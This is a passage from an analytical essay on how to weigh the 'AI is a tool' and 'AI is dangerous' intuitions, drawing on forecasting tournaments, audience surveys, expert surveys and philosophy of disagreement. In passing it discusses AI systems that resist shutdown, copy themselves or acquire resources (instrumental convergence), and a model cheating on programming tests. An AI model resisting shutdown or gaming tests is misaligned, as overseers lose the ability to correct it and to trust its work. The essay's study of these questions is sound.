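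The project followed a larger forecasting tournament in 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the tournament did not materially change either side's views, although people had incentives to share their best arguments. Critics suggested that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough, so the new project had only 22 participants and required much more of each.

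Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the earlier tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected each of them to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that would keep the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

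For eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each of them also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change those views. As extra preparation, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

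| Forecast of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptical group, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptical group, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean moved away from the concerned group. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

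The arguments do not explain much of this movement. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried gave this attention as their reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. A fifth had come to think an AI takeover was more likely than the kind of catastrophe in question, and the sixth gave no reason. To find out how much the discussions added, the researchers would have needed a similar group that only followed the news.

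The participants seem to have understood each other. In a final survey, they listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of its opponents' arguments closely matched what the opponents had written. The concerned group knew that the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. The sceptics knew that the concerned group was worried about rapid progress, unsolved problems in alignment, and companies with reasons to hurry. Some people on both sides still complained that the others had misunderstood them.

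Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, said in an interview that he saw no evidence that the two groups would have agreed after 1,000 hours (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Nobody has tried 1,000 hours, but the median sceptic spent 80, which is already far more than most people ever spend on the other side's case.

Researchers who collaborate with their opponents on other subjects don't often convert each other either. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. The scholars rarely gave up their original theories, though they often gained a more detailed understanding of the problem. All of them had finished or nearly finished their projects, so the sample leaves out people who gave up, who may have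 been more stubborn. The scholars could also run experiments to test their disagreements, which nobody can do for one about the year 2100.

### What would have changed their minds

The participants spent much of their time looking for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on 33. Rosenberg and colleagues then scored each question in two ways. A question's value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change her forecast, given how likely she thinks each answer is. Its value of discrimination is how much the answer should bring two people's forecasts closer or push them further apart.

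Here is an example of a question that is valuable to one person. A concerned participant gives catastrophe a probability of 25%. She thinks the answer to the question has a 20% chance of being yes, which would lower her forecast to 6.2%. A no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible forecasts average out at her present one:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Her possible levels of worry after the answer have to average out to her current level, because if she expected to be less worried on average, she should be less worried already. For at least half the people in each group, the researchers found a question at least 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

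The same rule limits how much a sceptic can expect to change her mind. If she gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1%, she can't consistently give herself more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. So if her low forecast barely changes, that is only weak evidence that she is closed-minded.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a body like it, would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The researchers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. According to Karger, the sceptics thought a yes was only about 1% likely, but a yes would have raised their forecasts from 0.1% to 1%. A no would have made the concerned group somewhat less worried. Several answers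 together might narrow the gap more, but the researchers did not ask about combinations.

The two sides can agree on a question and still interpret it differently. If they are asked to suppose that an AI system resists shutdown, a concerned participant may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a minor incident that only technically fits the description. Each would then use her existing view of AI to decide how much the evidence shows.

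### Two starting points, neither of them about tools

Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. The concerned group started from the idea that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

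The concerned group started close to the danger intuition, but the sceptics did not start from the tool intuition. Many of them seem to have thought that the world changes slowly but that AI could still escape human control in a few centuries. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would be better than people at more than 95% of economically important mental work, against 88% in the concerned group. They gave a 30% chance that, at some point in the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, against 40% in the concerned group. They also expected that by 2450 (2045 for the concerned group) AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. Few people who see AI as only a tool would predict this for any date.

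The study therefore provides some evidence about how well the danger intuition survives reflection, though only for 11 people who had already thought hard about it, and almost none about the tool intuition. The sceptics' steady forecasts rested on an intuition about the speed of change, so they don't support the intuition that software is a tool.

Later results don't show that one group is better at thinking about the future either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with experts from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall. Both also expected AI to take longer than it did to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts predicted 2030 and the superforecasters 2035, but AI systems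 had reached that standard by 2025.

### One evening at Harvard

People who have argued about AI for years may already have made all the changes that reflection would cause, so newcomers' views have more room to change. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case for danger in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physicist who teaches at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One objection was that systems trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human goals. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

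Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to stop them. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89. The median rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

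The changes depended on how much people had already heard about the arguments:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

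The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. Only two experts (20%) became less worried, so the fall in that group could easily be due to chance.

How familiar people were with the arguments had no significant relation to their estimates before the talk. If hearing the case for danger raised people's estimates for good, those who had heard a great deal of it should have arrived with higher estimates. So we can't conclude that the experienced people had settled, considered views and the newcomers didn't. The effect may fade after a few weeks, or people may later hear good replies. Perhaps also the less familiar people who came were unusually worried. Kestin and Soares describe no later survey that could have shown whether the increase lasted.

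The newcomers' confidence is misleading too. People who knew a little about the subject became more confident by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest rise of any group. People whose estimates went up also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity, but a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not he is right. A rise in confidence that accompanies a change of mind is therefore weak evidence that the new view will last.

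The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares was both the main speaker and a co-author of the study. The survey was anonymous, but some people may have felt pressure to sound more worried after hearing about the danger for an hour. A fairer experiment would send half the audience, chosen at random, to an equally good talk for the tool side. If newcomers moved towards whichever speaker they heard, the experiment would give little support to either intuition.

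### What counts as passing

An intuition passes the reflection test if most of the people who have it keep it under three conditions:

1. **They have met the best opposing case.** The other side should prepare the material. Each person should then be able to summarise it in a way the other side accepts.
2. **Someone has recorded every change.** Each person should write down how confident she is before and after, with her reason. The record should include changes in both directions and separate those due to the arguments from those due to the news.
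3. **They still have it later.** Someone should ask again after a few months, without reminding them of their earlier answers.

Both sides need to do the same amount of work. The forecasting sceptics read more of the other side's case and spent more than twice as long on the project, so comparing how much each group changed its views would be unfair even if the groups had held the two intuitions being tested.

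It also helps to answer each person's own reasons. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which an AI system talked with people about their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. These conversations substantially and durably weakened the belief, although many researchers had thought such beliefs almost immune to evidence. Someone who trusts software because she can read its code needs a different challenge from someone who trusts it because companies have strong reasons to keep it under control.

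Suppose 50 people accept the tool claim and 50 accept the danger claim. After meeting the best opposing case, 15 people on the tool side and 5 on the danger side change their minds. So 70% of the tool side and 90% of the danger side still hold their claims, a gap of 20 points that is probably too large to be chance. Three months later, 8 of the 15 and 1 of the 5 have gone back to their old opinions, which raises the figures to 86% and 92%. With groups this small, a gap of 6 points could easily be chance. The first survey alone would have favoured the danger claim, but with the follow-up the results no longer favour either side.

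### When both intuitions hold firm

If nearly everyone on both sides keeps their intuition after reflection, the tie remains, because that result is about as likely whichever claim is true. At most one of the two claims is true, which means many people have kept a mistaken intuition. The newcomer has learned only that neither intuition is a snap judgement that disappears when people think about it.

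One intuition may be more stable than the other for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as entrenchment. People who have defended a view for years have an answer ready for every objection, and some of those answers protect the view from any evidence. The same paper on conspiracy theories notes that believers can treat evidence against a plot as proof that the plot goes deeper. In the AI dispute, one person might say that every well-behaved system is hiding its real goals, while another might say that somebody must have told every badly behaved system to act that way. Either explanation could be right about a particular system, but someone who gives it every time is no longer using the evidence.

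One can check for entrenchment by asking people in advance what would change their minds and by how much. The forecasting sceptics said they would be about ten times as worried if AI systems were found to be able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown, so their steady forecasts were not simply a refusal to learn.

Group loyalty can also keep opinions steady. Rosenberg and colleagues found that a highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. They think the more likely explanation is that people trust their peers' reasoning and would see a change of view as a sign of new evidence, though some may just want to agree with their friends. Either way, if 11 people are waiting for one another to change their minds, their answers are not 11 independent results. Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting answers privately and not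 telling participants how their own side answered until the end.

Selection is harder to notice, because the people who changed their minds may be missing. Imagine 100 programmers who start with the tool intuition. After studying the arguments, 20 of them come to think that AI is dangerous, and 15 of those leave for jobs in AI safety. In a survey of the 85 who remain, 80 of them, or 94%, would still have the intuition they started with, compared with 80% of the original group. A survey of safety researchers would have the same fault if people who stopped worrying about AI had gone back to ordinary programming. To avoid this, researchers have to list everyone at the start and ask all of them again, including those who have left.

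## Testing whether each intuition depends on the theory in dispute

An astrologer learns that her new colleague was born in early November and finds it obvious that he is secretive, like other Scorpios. She might keep this impression however someone described him, and even after hearing every objection to astrology. But the impression can't support astrology against a sceptic, because she wouldn't have it if she didn't already believe in astrology. The independence test checks whether the AI intuitions have the same fault.

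Suppose 95% of astrologers would find the man secretive whether or not the stars affect anyone's character. Their impressions then don't change the odds that astrology is true. Colleagues who don't know his birthday could still provide evidence for astrology, if they would be more likely to find him secretive when it is true than when it is false. Only impressions that people formed without using the theory count as evidence.

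An intuition that comes from a theory can still be reliable. A physicist who looks at plans for a perpetual motion machine sees at once that it won't work. Her intuition depends on thermodynamics, which many experiments support, and it is as reliable as that theory. But it adds nothing to the case for thermodynamics, because counting it alongside the experiments would count the same evidence twice.

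### Begging the question and failing to persuade

People in a standoff often accuse each other of begging the question, which means assuming what they are supposed to prove. According to *Begging the Question*, a main purpose of argument is to increase the confidence a person can reasonably have in the conclusion, and a question-begging argument fails to do so. Whether an argument begs the question usually depends on what the listener already believes, so it is easy to confuse begging the question with merely failing to persuade.

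Suppose a man remembers leaving his keys in the kitchen and infers that they are not in the car. His wife is sure they are in the car, so she thinks he has misremembered. His argument doesn't persuade her, but his memory supports his premise independently of any opinion about the car. Now suppose he remembers nothing and says the keys are in the kitchen only because he is sure they aren't in the car. The same argument now gives nobody, including him, a reason to believe its conclusion.

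James Pryor defended a similar distinction in 2004. According to McPherson's *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, Pryor thinks Moore's argument from his hands can help justify our belief in an external world but is ineffective against a sceptic, while Kelly thinks it also gives the sceptic a reason to change her mind.

An intuition doesn't fail the independence test just because the other side rejects it. In the AI dispute, someone might argue that AI cannot deceive people because deception requires goals and programs have none. She begs the question if she believes that programs have no goals only because she already sees AI as a tool. But if she has studied many programs and found nothing in them that works like a goal, she has a reason her opponents can examine, even if it doesn't persuade them.

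### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends a principle he calls Independence. When I decide whether another person's belief about a claim should change mine, I should judge how far to trust their belief without relying on the reasoning behind my initial belief. The principle rules out saying "She disagrees with me about this, but I'm right, so she must be wrong and I can ignore her," a reply that a beginner could use to dismiss any number of experts.

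In Christensen's main example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One calculates $43 and the other $45. Neither can fairly argue that the other's answer is wrong and so she must have made a mistake. Even most philosophers who reject Christensen's general view agree that both friends should become much less confident.

He uses another example to show why people have to set some of their own reasoning aside. He imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that makes people worse at algebra without their noticing. If there is a 50% chance that he has taken it, he cannot reassure himself by doing the algebra again, because it would feel just as clear if he were drugged. Correct mathematical reasons are also conclusive, so if he gave them full weight, no evidence about the drug could lower his confidence. Philosophers disagree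 about how far someone should move towards the view of an equally able opponent, but anyone who takes evidence of her own mistakes seriously has to set some of her reasoning aside.

Independence still leaves people many reasons they can use. Suppose a woman works out the bill several times on paper and with a calculator, always gets $43, and then hears that her friend has done the same and always gets $45. She can reasonably go on trusting her answer, because she knows that she is sober, attentive and not joking, and she can't be as sure of this about her friend. This reasoning is about how she reached her answer, not the answer itself, so she could have written it down before the bill arrived. Similarly, an AI researcher can cite her record of predictions or the experiments she has read about, but she can't argue that her opponent must be confused because software is obviously a tool.

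### How much to set aside

The two friends agree about nearly everything except the bill. Christensen also discusses a harder case, which Adam Elga described in 2007. In it, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and many related moral, religious and factual questions. Elga thought that if Ann set all of these aside, there would be no fact about how reliable she considers Beth, because too little would remain to judge Beth by.

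Christensen isn't sure that so little would remain, since Ann would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. In his view, neutral ground shrinks gradually as a dispute widens, and so does the pressure on each side to give way. His extreme case is a man in a foil hat who says nearly everyone is deluded. The man disputes almost everything you could use to assess him, but you needn't give up your beliefs, because you have no good reason to think he is as reliable as you are.

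Christensen also suggests setting aside only the disputed part of the reasoning. If both friends accept that each share is $42.87 before rounding to the nearest dollar, one of them can use that figure to reject $45. People arguing about AI have more undisputed claims to draw on than Ann and Beth. For instance, either side can rely on anything in the joint statement by Kokotajlo's group and Narayanan and Kapoor.

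Christensen describes when it is reasonable to argue that opponents who are wrong about so many things must be bad at thinking about the subject. Suppose 99% of almanacs are correct 98% of the time, and the other 1% are correct only 1% of the time. You know that yours is a good one. You look up a yes-or-no fact, and a stranger's almanac gives the opposite answer. Your confidence in your almanac's answer should fall from 98% to about 60%. But if the two almanacs disagree about 17 unrelated facts in a row, the stranger almost certainly has a bad one, and you can go back to trusting yours.

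The argument works only if the facts are unrelated and you have a separate reason to trust your almanac. Neither condition holds for most people arguing about AI. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will probably also think that people can switch it off and that warnings about it are exaggerated, so your three disagreements with her may amount to only one.

### Lord's objection

Lord (2013) argues in *From Independence to Conciliationism* that Independence is false. Suppose you live at 10 Maple Street, where letters keep arriving for a former tenant called Adams. Priscilla, who sorts mail at the post office, sees the letters and believes that Adams lives there. You know that only you and your roommate live there, because you signed the lease and have seen the rooms. Lord thinks you can dismiss Priscilla's belief for these reasons, but Independence forbids it, because they are the reasons behind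 your own belief. You could say instead that you have more evidence than she does. Lord finds it bizarre that you could mention having the evidence but not the evidence itself.

Lord also rejects a version of the principle limited to disputes between equally able people with the same evidence. He imagines that your roommate Mark is normally as good as you at such questions, has seen the same lease and the same rooms, and still thinks that Adams lives there. Lord thinks you can dismiss Mark's belief because the evidence against it is so strong. He concludes only that no principle like Independence can show that people must give way to their equals, and leaves open whether they sometimes must. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives further counterexamples and defends a revised principle.

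Lord's cases are a good reason to reject a rule that excludes all of a person's original evidence, but the tie-breaker doesn't need a rule that strict. A stranger with no opinion about Adams could read the lease, walk through the flat, and reach your conclusion, so your evidence doesn't depend on the disputed belief and passes the test. But if you thought the flat looked empty of Adams's things only because you were already sure she had moved out, you should not use that impression, because a stranger could not use it.

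### Evidence that everyone accepts

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson (not the Williamson whose work on modus ponens and modus tollens appears in earlier sections) argued that nobody has to convince every opponent before using a piece of evidence. He was arguing against Evidence Neutrality, the idea that people investigating a question can always, in principle, come to know together whether a given claim counts as evidence (as quoted in Weatherson 2009, *Evidence Neutrality*).

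Timothy Williamson's counterexample is a sceptic who doubts reason itself, and who challenges so much that too little shared evidence remains to judge the dispute. Weatherson compares this to a remark by David Lewis about philosophers who accept some contradictions. Lewis admitted that they had left him no undisputed premises with which to answer them, and concluded that philosophers don't always have to defend their claims from such premises. Otherwise one stubborn person could take away everyone else's evidence by refusing to accept it. In an earlier paper, *Philosophical 'Intuitions' and Scepticism about Judgement* (2004), Williamson used the phrase "impossible ideal" for evidence that people can always identify without any problem.

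Weatherson defends a weaker form of neutrality, in which people agree on which facts are relevant but may disagree about which side those facts support. He thinks the sceptics don't refute this version, because a person can accept every premise and still refuse to draw the conclusion, as the Tortoise does in Lewis Carroll's story each time Achilles adds a premise. Cloos argues that the verdict on neutrality also changes if people can count false claims as evidence (*Williamson on Evidence Neutrality*, 2009).

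The weaker form suits the AI dispute. Both sides can accept that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tests, and that this is relevant, while disagreeing about what it implies for agents that outmatch people. The newcomer needs evidence she can assess without first joining a side, even if the most committed person on either side would reject it.

### A usable version of the test

1. **Name the theory.** For each intuition, find a disputed theory that might be producing it.
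2. **Set aside only what the other side disputes.** Agreed facts stay available to both sides, whoever noticed them first.
3. **Look for the intuition without the theory.** Ask people who have never met the theory, and people who know it but reject it.
4. **Compare the two intuitions.** The one that more people have without its theory does better.
5. **Judge the theories on their own evidence.** If an intuition comes only from a theory, the theory may still be true, but the intuition gives no extra reason to believe it.

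A person can quickly test her own intuition by supposing that the theory is false and noticing whether the intuition goes away. This is only a rough guide, since people often don't know where their beliefs came from. Surveys of people who have never encountered the theory are better, but other influences may have shaped those people's intuitions. For example, someone who knows nothing about computers will have an opinion of AI that doesn't depend on either side's theory, but it may come largely from a film.

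### What each intuition needs

The danger intuition might come from a theory called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals. An agent that runs a warehouse and an agent that searches for new drugs are both more likely to succeed if they stay switched on, have plenty of money and computing power, and prevent people from changing their goals. If the theory is right, an agent might resist being switched off even though nobody designed it to protect itself.

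People can believe that AI is dangerous without accepting the theory of instrumental convergence. A machine that nobody can stop is dangerous whether or not it has goals, just as a runaway train is. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project started from what happened to other species when humans spread. But that comparison needs a reason to think AI would compete with people. Humans competed with other animals for food and land, which a program doesn't need. Instrumental convergence would supply a motive, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. So people can be wary of powerful things that nobody controls without relying on the theory, but expecting AI agents to act as rivals probably does depend on it, unless people have seen such agents do so.

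The tool intuition might come from the theory that programs do only what someone specified. A programmer can believe something close to this because in twenty years she has traced every bug to an instruction that somebody wrote. Her experience doesn't depend on any theory about advanced AI. But developers train a modern AI model on examples and rewards rather than writing its behaviour line by line. She can extend her experience to the model only by assuming that training also specifies what a program will do, which the danger side disputes.

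People who have never written a program may still have the tool intuition, because the machines in their homes have no plans of their own. An intuition formed this way doesn't depend on a theory of programming either, but a toaster is very different from an agent that works for weeks and chooses its own steps.

The tool intuition is harder to separate from its theory than the danger intuition is, because the tool intuition and its theory make nearly the same claim. Someone who defends "programs do only what was specified" by saying that software obviously does only what people make it or tell it to do is repeating the claim. The danger intuition is about what will happen if people fail to control a powerful agent, and instrumental convergence is one possible explanation of why it would happen. This gives the danger side a slight advantage in principle, but it doesn't show how many people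 have either intuition without its theory.

### Field's survey of experts

The most relevant data come from Field's survey, the one that found the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" clusters. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. The 111 participants were mainly academics. About 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

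Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For five of these statements, the table gives the overall share who agreed and the average rating in each profession.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
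| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with any one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, which is what Field means by the tool cluster. The last two statements belong to the agent cluster. People in the tool cluster also tended to want AGI sooner. One participant wrote that large language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives", which is close to the tool intuition.

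Field also recorded how well participants knew some technical terms, including "instrumental convergence" and "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people). According to the abstract, 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the idea fairly well or better. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The remaining 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

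These figures are some evidence that the danger intuition can exist without the theory. If 51% expected self-preservation drives and only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, at least 14% expected the drives without knowing the theory by that name, though they may have met the same idea under another. The statement about drives is also closer to the theory's conclusion than to the danger intuition, since a person could expect such drives and still trust people to control them.

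The professions differed surprisingly little on this statement, with safety researchers' average rating only about a third of a point above everyone else's. The gap was about one and a half points on whether people can always turn AI off. Safety researchers therefore stood out much more for doubting human control than for believing in these drives. But there were at most about ten safety researchers, so a few different people could have changed their averages noticeably.

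Familiarity with the terms did go with more concern:

- Among people who knew instrumental convergence better, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, against 41% of the others.
- Among people who knew scalable oversight fairly well or better, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, against 41% of the others.

Only the comparison for instrumental convergence bears directly on the tool intuition, and it is the weaker of the two. If "knew better" again means "fairly well or better", it compares about 23 people with 88, so the 12-point gap could easily be due to chance. The 26-point gap for scalable oversight is harder to explain by chance. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, but this accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

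Field also ran an experiment in which he randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts to read: an excerpt from the AI researcher Stuart Russell about alignment, Bill Joy's general warning about technology, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Participants then rated the nine statements again. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant effect. He thinks this supports the idea that the two clusters are stable worldviews. The experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect, because only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 for each text.

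### Complacency or indoctrination

Field suggests that some experts may dismiss the risks because they don't know the research, rather than because they have considered it and disagree. The tool side can answer that people who spend years learning why agents would seek power come to see powerful agents as a threat, just as an astrologer comes to see Scorpios as secretive. Both explanations predict the correlation that Field found.

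The correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI choose to study the theory. That seems likely for at least some of the safety researchers, and they may be a large share of the few people who knew the terms well. An easy check would be to leave the safety researchers out of the comparison.

Field's findings about what participants knew don't favour either reading. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so if unfamiliarity with safety research makes some people complacent, unfamiliarity with how the systems work could make others alarmed. Field also didn't ask whether participants believed that programs do only what someone specified, so we can't tell from his survey how far the tool intuition depends on that theory.

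A better study would start with people who have encountered neither theory, such as first-year students. Researchers would ask them about the danger claim and the tool claim, then randomly assign them to three groups. One group would learn about instrumental convergence, another would learn an equally well-argued case that programs do only what was specified, and the third would study something unrelated. The researchers would ask the same questions again immediately afterwards and a few months later.

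The answers before the lessons would show how many people have each intuition without knowing its theory, which is what we need to know to test for independence. Comparing them with the answers afterwards would show how many more people have the intuition after learning the theory. If learning about instrumental convergence didn't change people's answers, the correlation in Field's survey would probably be due to worried people seeking out the theory.

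If the lessons made people more worried, that alone would not show whether they had been complacent before or were indoctrinated by the lessons, because people can become more worried by learning something true or by absorbing a mistake. It would help to look at students who understood instrumental convergence but did not believe it. If believing the theory produces the intuition, these students should be no more worried than students who had never heard of it. If they had been complacent because they had never thought about how hard control might be, they could become more worried while still rejecting the theory.

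Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 100 students. In the group that studies instrumental convergence, 40 accept the danger claim before the lessons and 70 accept it afterwards, including 38 of the original 40. So 38 of the final 70, or 54%, already held the claim before they learned the theory. In the group that studies the case for specification, 60 accept the tool claim before the lessons and 72 accept it afterwards, including 57 of the original 60. So 57 of the final 72, or 79%, already held that claim. If the unrelated group's answers barely changed, the result would favour the tool intuition on this test. It would not show that instrumental convergence is false, and the 32 students whom the theory persuaded might have been right to change their minds.

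## Asking why people have each intuition

In the explanation test, we look for the best account of why people have each AI intuition and check whether the truth of the intuition is part of that account. Suppose a woman believes her neighbour is a burglar. If she saw him climb out of someone's window with a television, his being a burglar helps explain her belief. If he only reminds her of a burglar in a film, she would believe it whether or not he had ever stolen anything.

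A debunking explanation of a belief identifies causes that would lead people to hold it whether or not it were true. On a vindicating explanation, people hold the belief at least partly because it is true. In the woman's case, the explanation involving the film debunks her belief, and the one involving the television vindicates it.

### Harman's proton

The philosopher Gilbert Harman drew a similar contrast in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist watches a cloud chamber, a box of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails. She sees a trail and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of her thought includes a real proton, which left the trail. Harman also imagined someone who turns a corner, finds young people setting fire to a cat, and judges at once that it is wrong. He thought we could fully explain this judgement by what the young people did and by the observer's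 psychology and upbringing. Adding that the act really is wrong would explain nothing more. Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that moral facts do explain things, as when people explain what Hitler did by saying that he was depraved.

Both AI claims are factual, like the one about the proton, because they are about how machines will behave. A future disaster can't cause anyone's present fear, but a belief about the future can still have a vindicating explanation. For example, dark clouds make people expect rain and also bring the rain, so the expectation is connected with the truth. An AI intuition would have this kind of explanation if the facts that led people to it were the same facts that will make agents obedient or dangerous.

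### The form of a debunking argument

Debunking arguments usually have three steps:

1. A certain cause explains why people hold the belief.
2. That cause would have led them to hold it whether or not it was true.
3. So the fact that they hold it is no evidence that it is true.

Every belief has causes, so the first step alone is harmless. The second step does the damage.

The best-known recent version is about evolution. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, points out that people in nearly every culture think they have reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. Natural selection would favour these tendencies, since a creature inclined to attack its own young, for example, would leave few or no descendants. Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or right independently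 of anyone's attitudes, by asking realists how evolution is related to these independent truths.

If there is no relation, our values would lead us to the truth only by luck. If there is a relation, realists can say that ancestors who grasped the truth about value survived better. Street thinks another explanation is simpler and clearer. The judgement that we should help those who help us made our ancestors return favours, which helped them survive whether or not the judgement was true, much as a reflex helps by pulling a hand away from a hot surface. She finds it implausible that most of our values are mistaken, so she concludes that realism is false.

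The same reasoning does not debunk a fear of leopards. Running from leopards helped our ancestors because leopards kill people, so the best evolutionary explanation of the fear includes the fact that it is accurate. If the danger intuition grew out of fears like this one, its evolutionary origin vindicates it for leopards but doesn't settle whether it is reliable about machines.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, doubts that explaining why someone has an intuition adds anything to ordinary evidence of error. Often the cause of a belief is also a good reason for it. In White's example, he believes that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. In a more worrying case, the philosopher G. A. Cohen accepted the distinction between sentences true by their meaning and sentences true because of the facts, which Quine had rejected. Cohen suspected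 that he accepted it because he had studied at Oxford rather than at Harvard, where Quine taught. But he should be worried by the fact that equally able people at Harvard knew the same arguments and reached the opposite view, and he could have learned that without any theory about how Oxford influences its students.

If White is right, telling a programmer "You only think that because you write software" adds little to her knowledge that able people in other jobs disagree with her. A useful explanation would have to show that writing software makes people bad at judging this kind of question. So we need to know when experience produces reliable intuitions.

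### When experience makes an intuition reliable

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions go right. They worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that people develop skilled intuitions only under two conditions:

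- Their surroundings are regular enough to contain reliable cues.
- They can learn those cues through long practice, with prompt and clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who questioned them closely found real cues, a few of them the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. People who pick shares don't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Experts who make long-term political forecasts don't meet it either. In a roughly fifteen-year study by Philip Tetlock, they did no better than people who simply read newspapers.

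Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease, which made his predictions look accurate.

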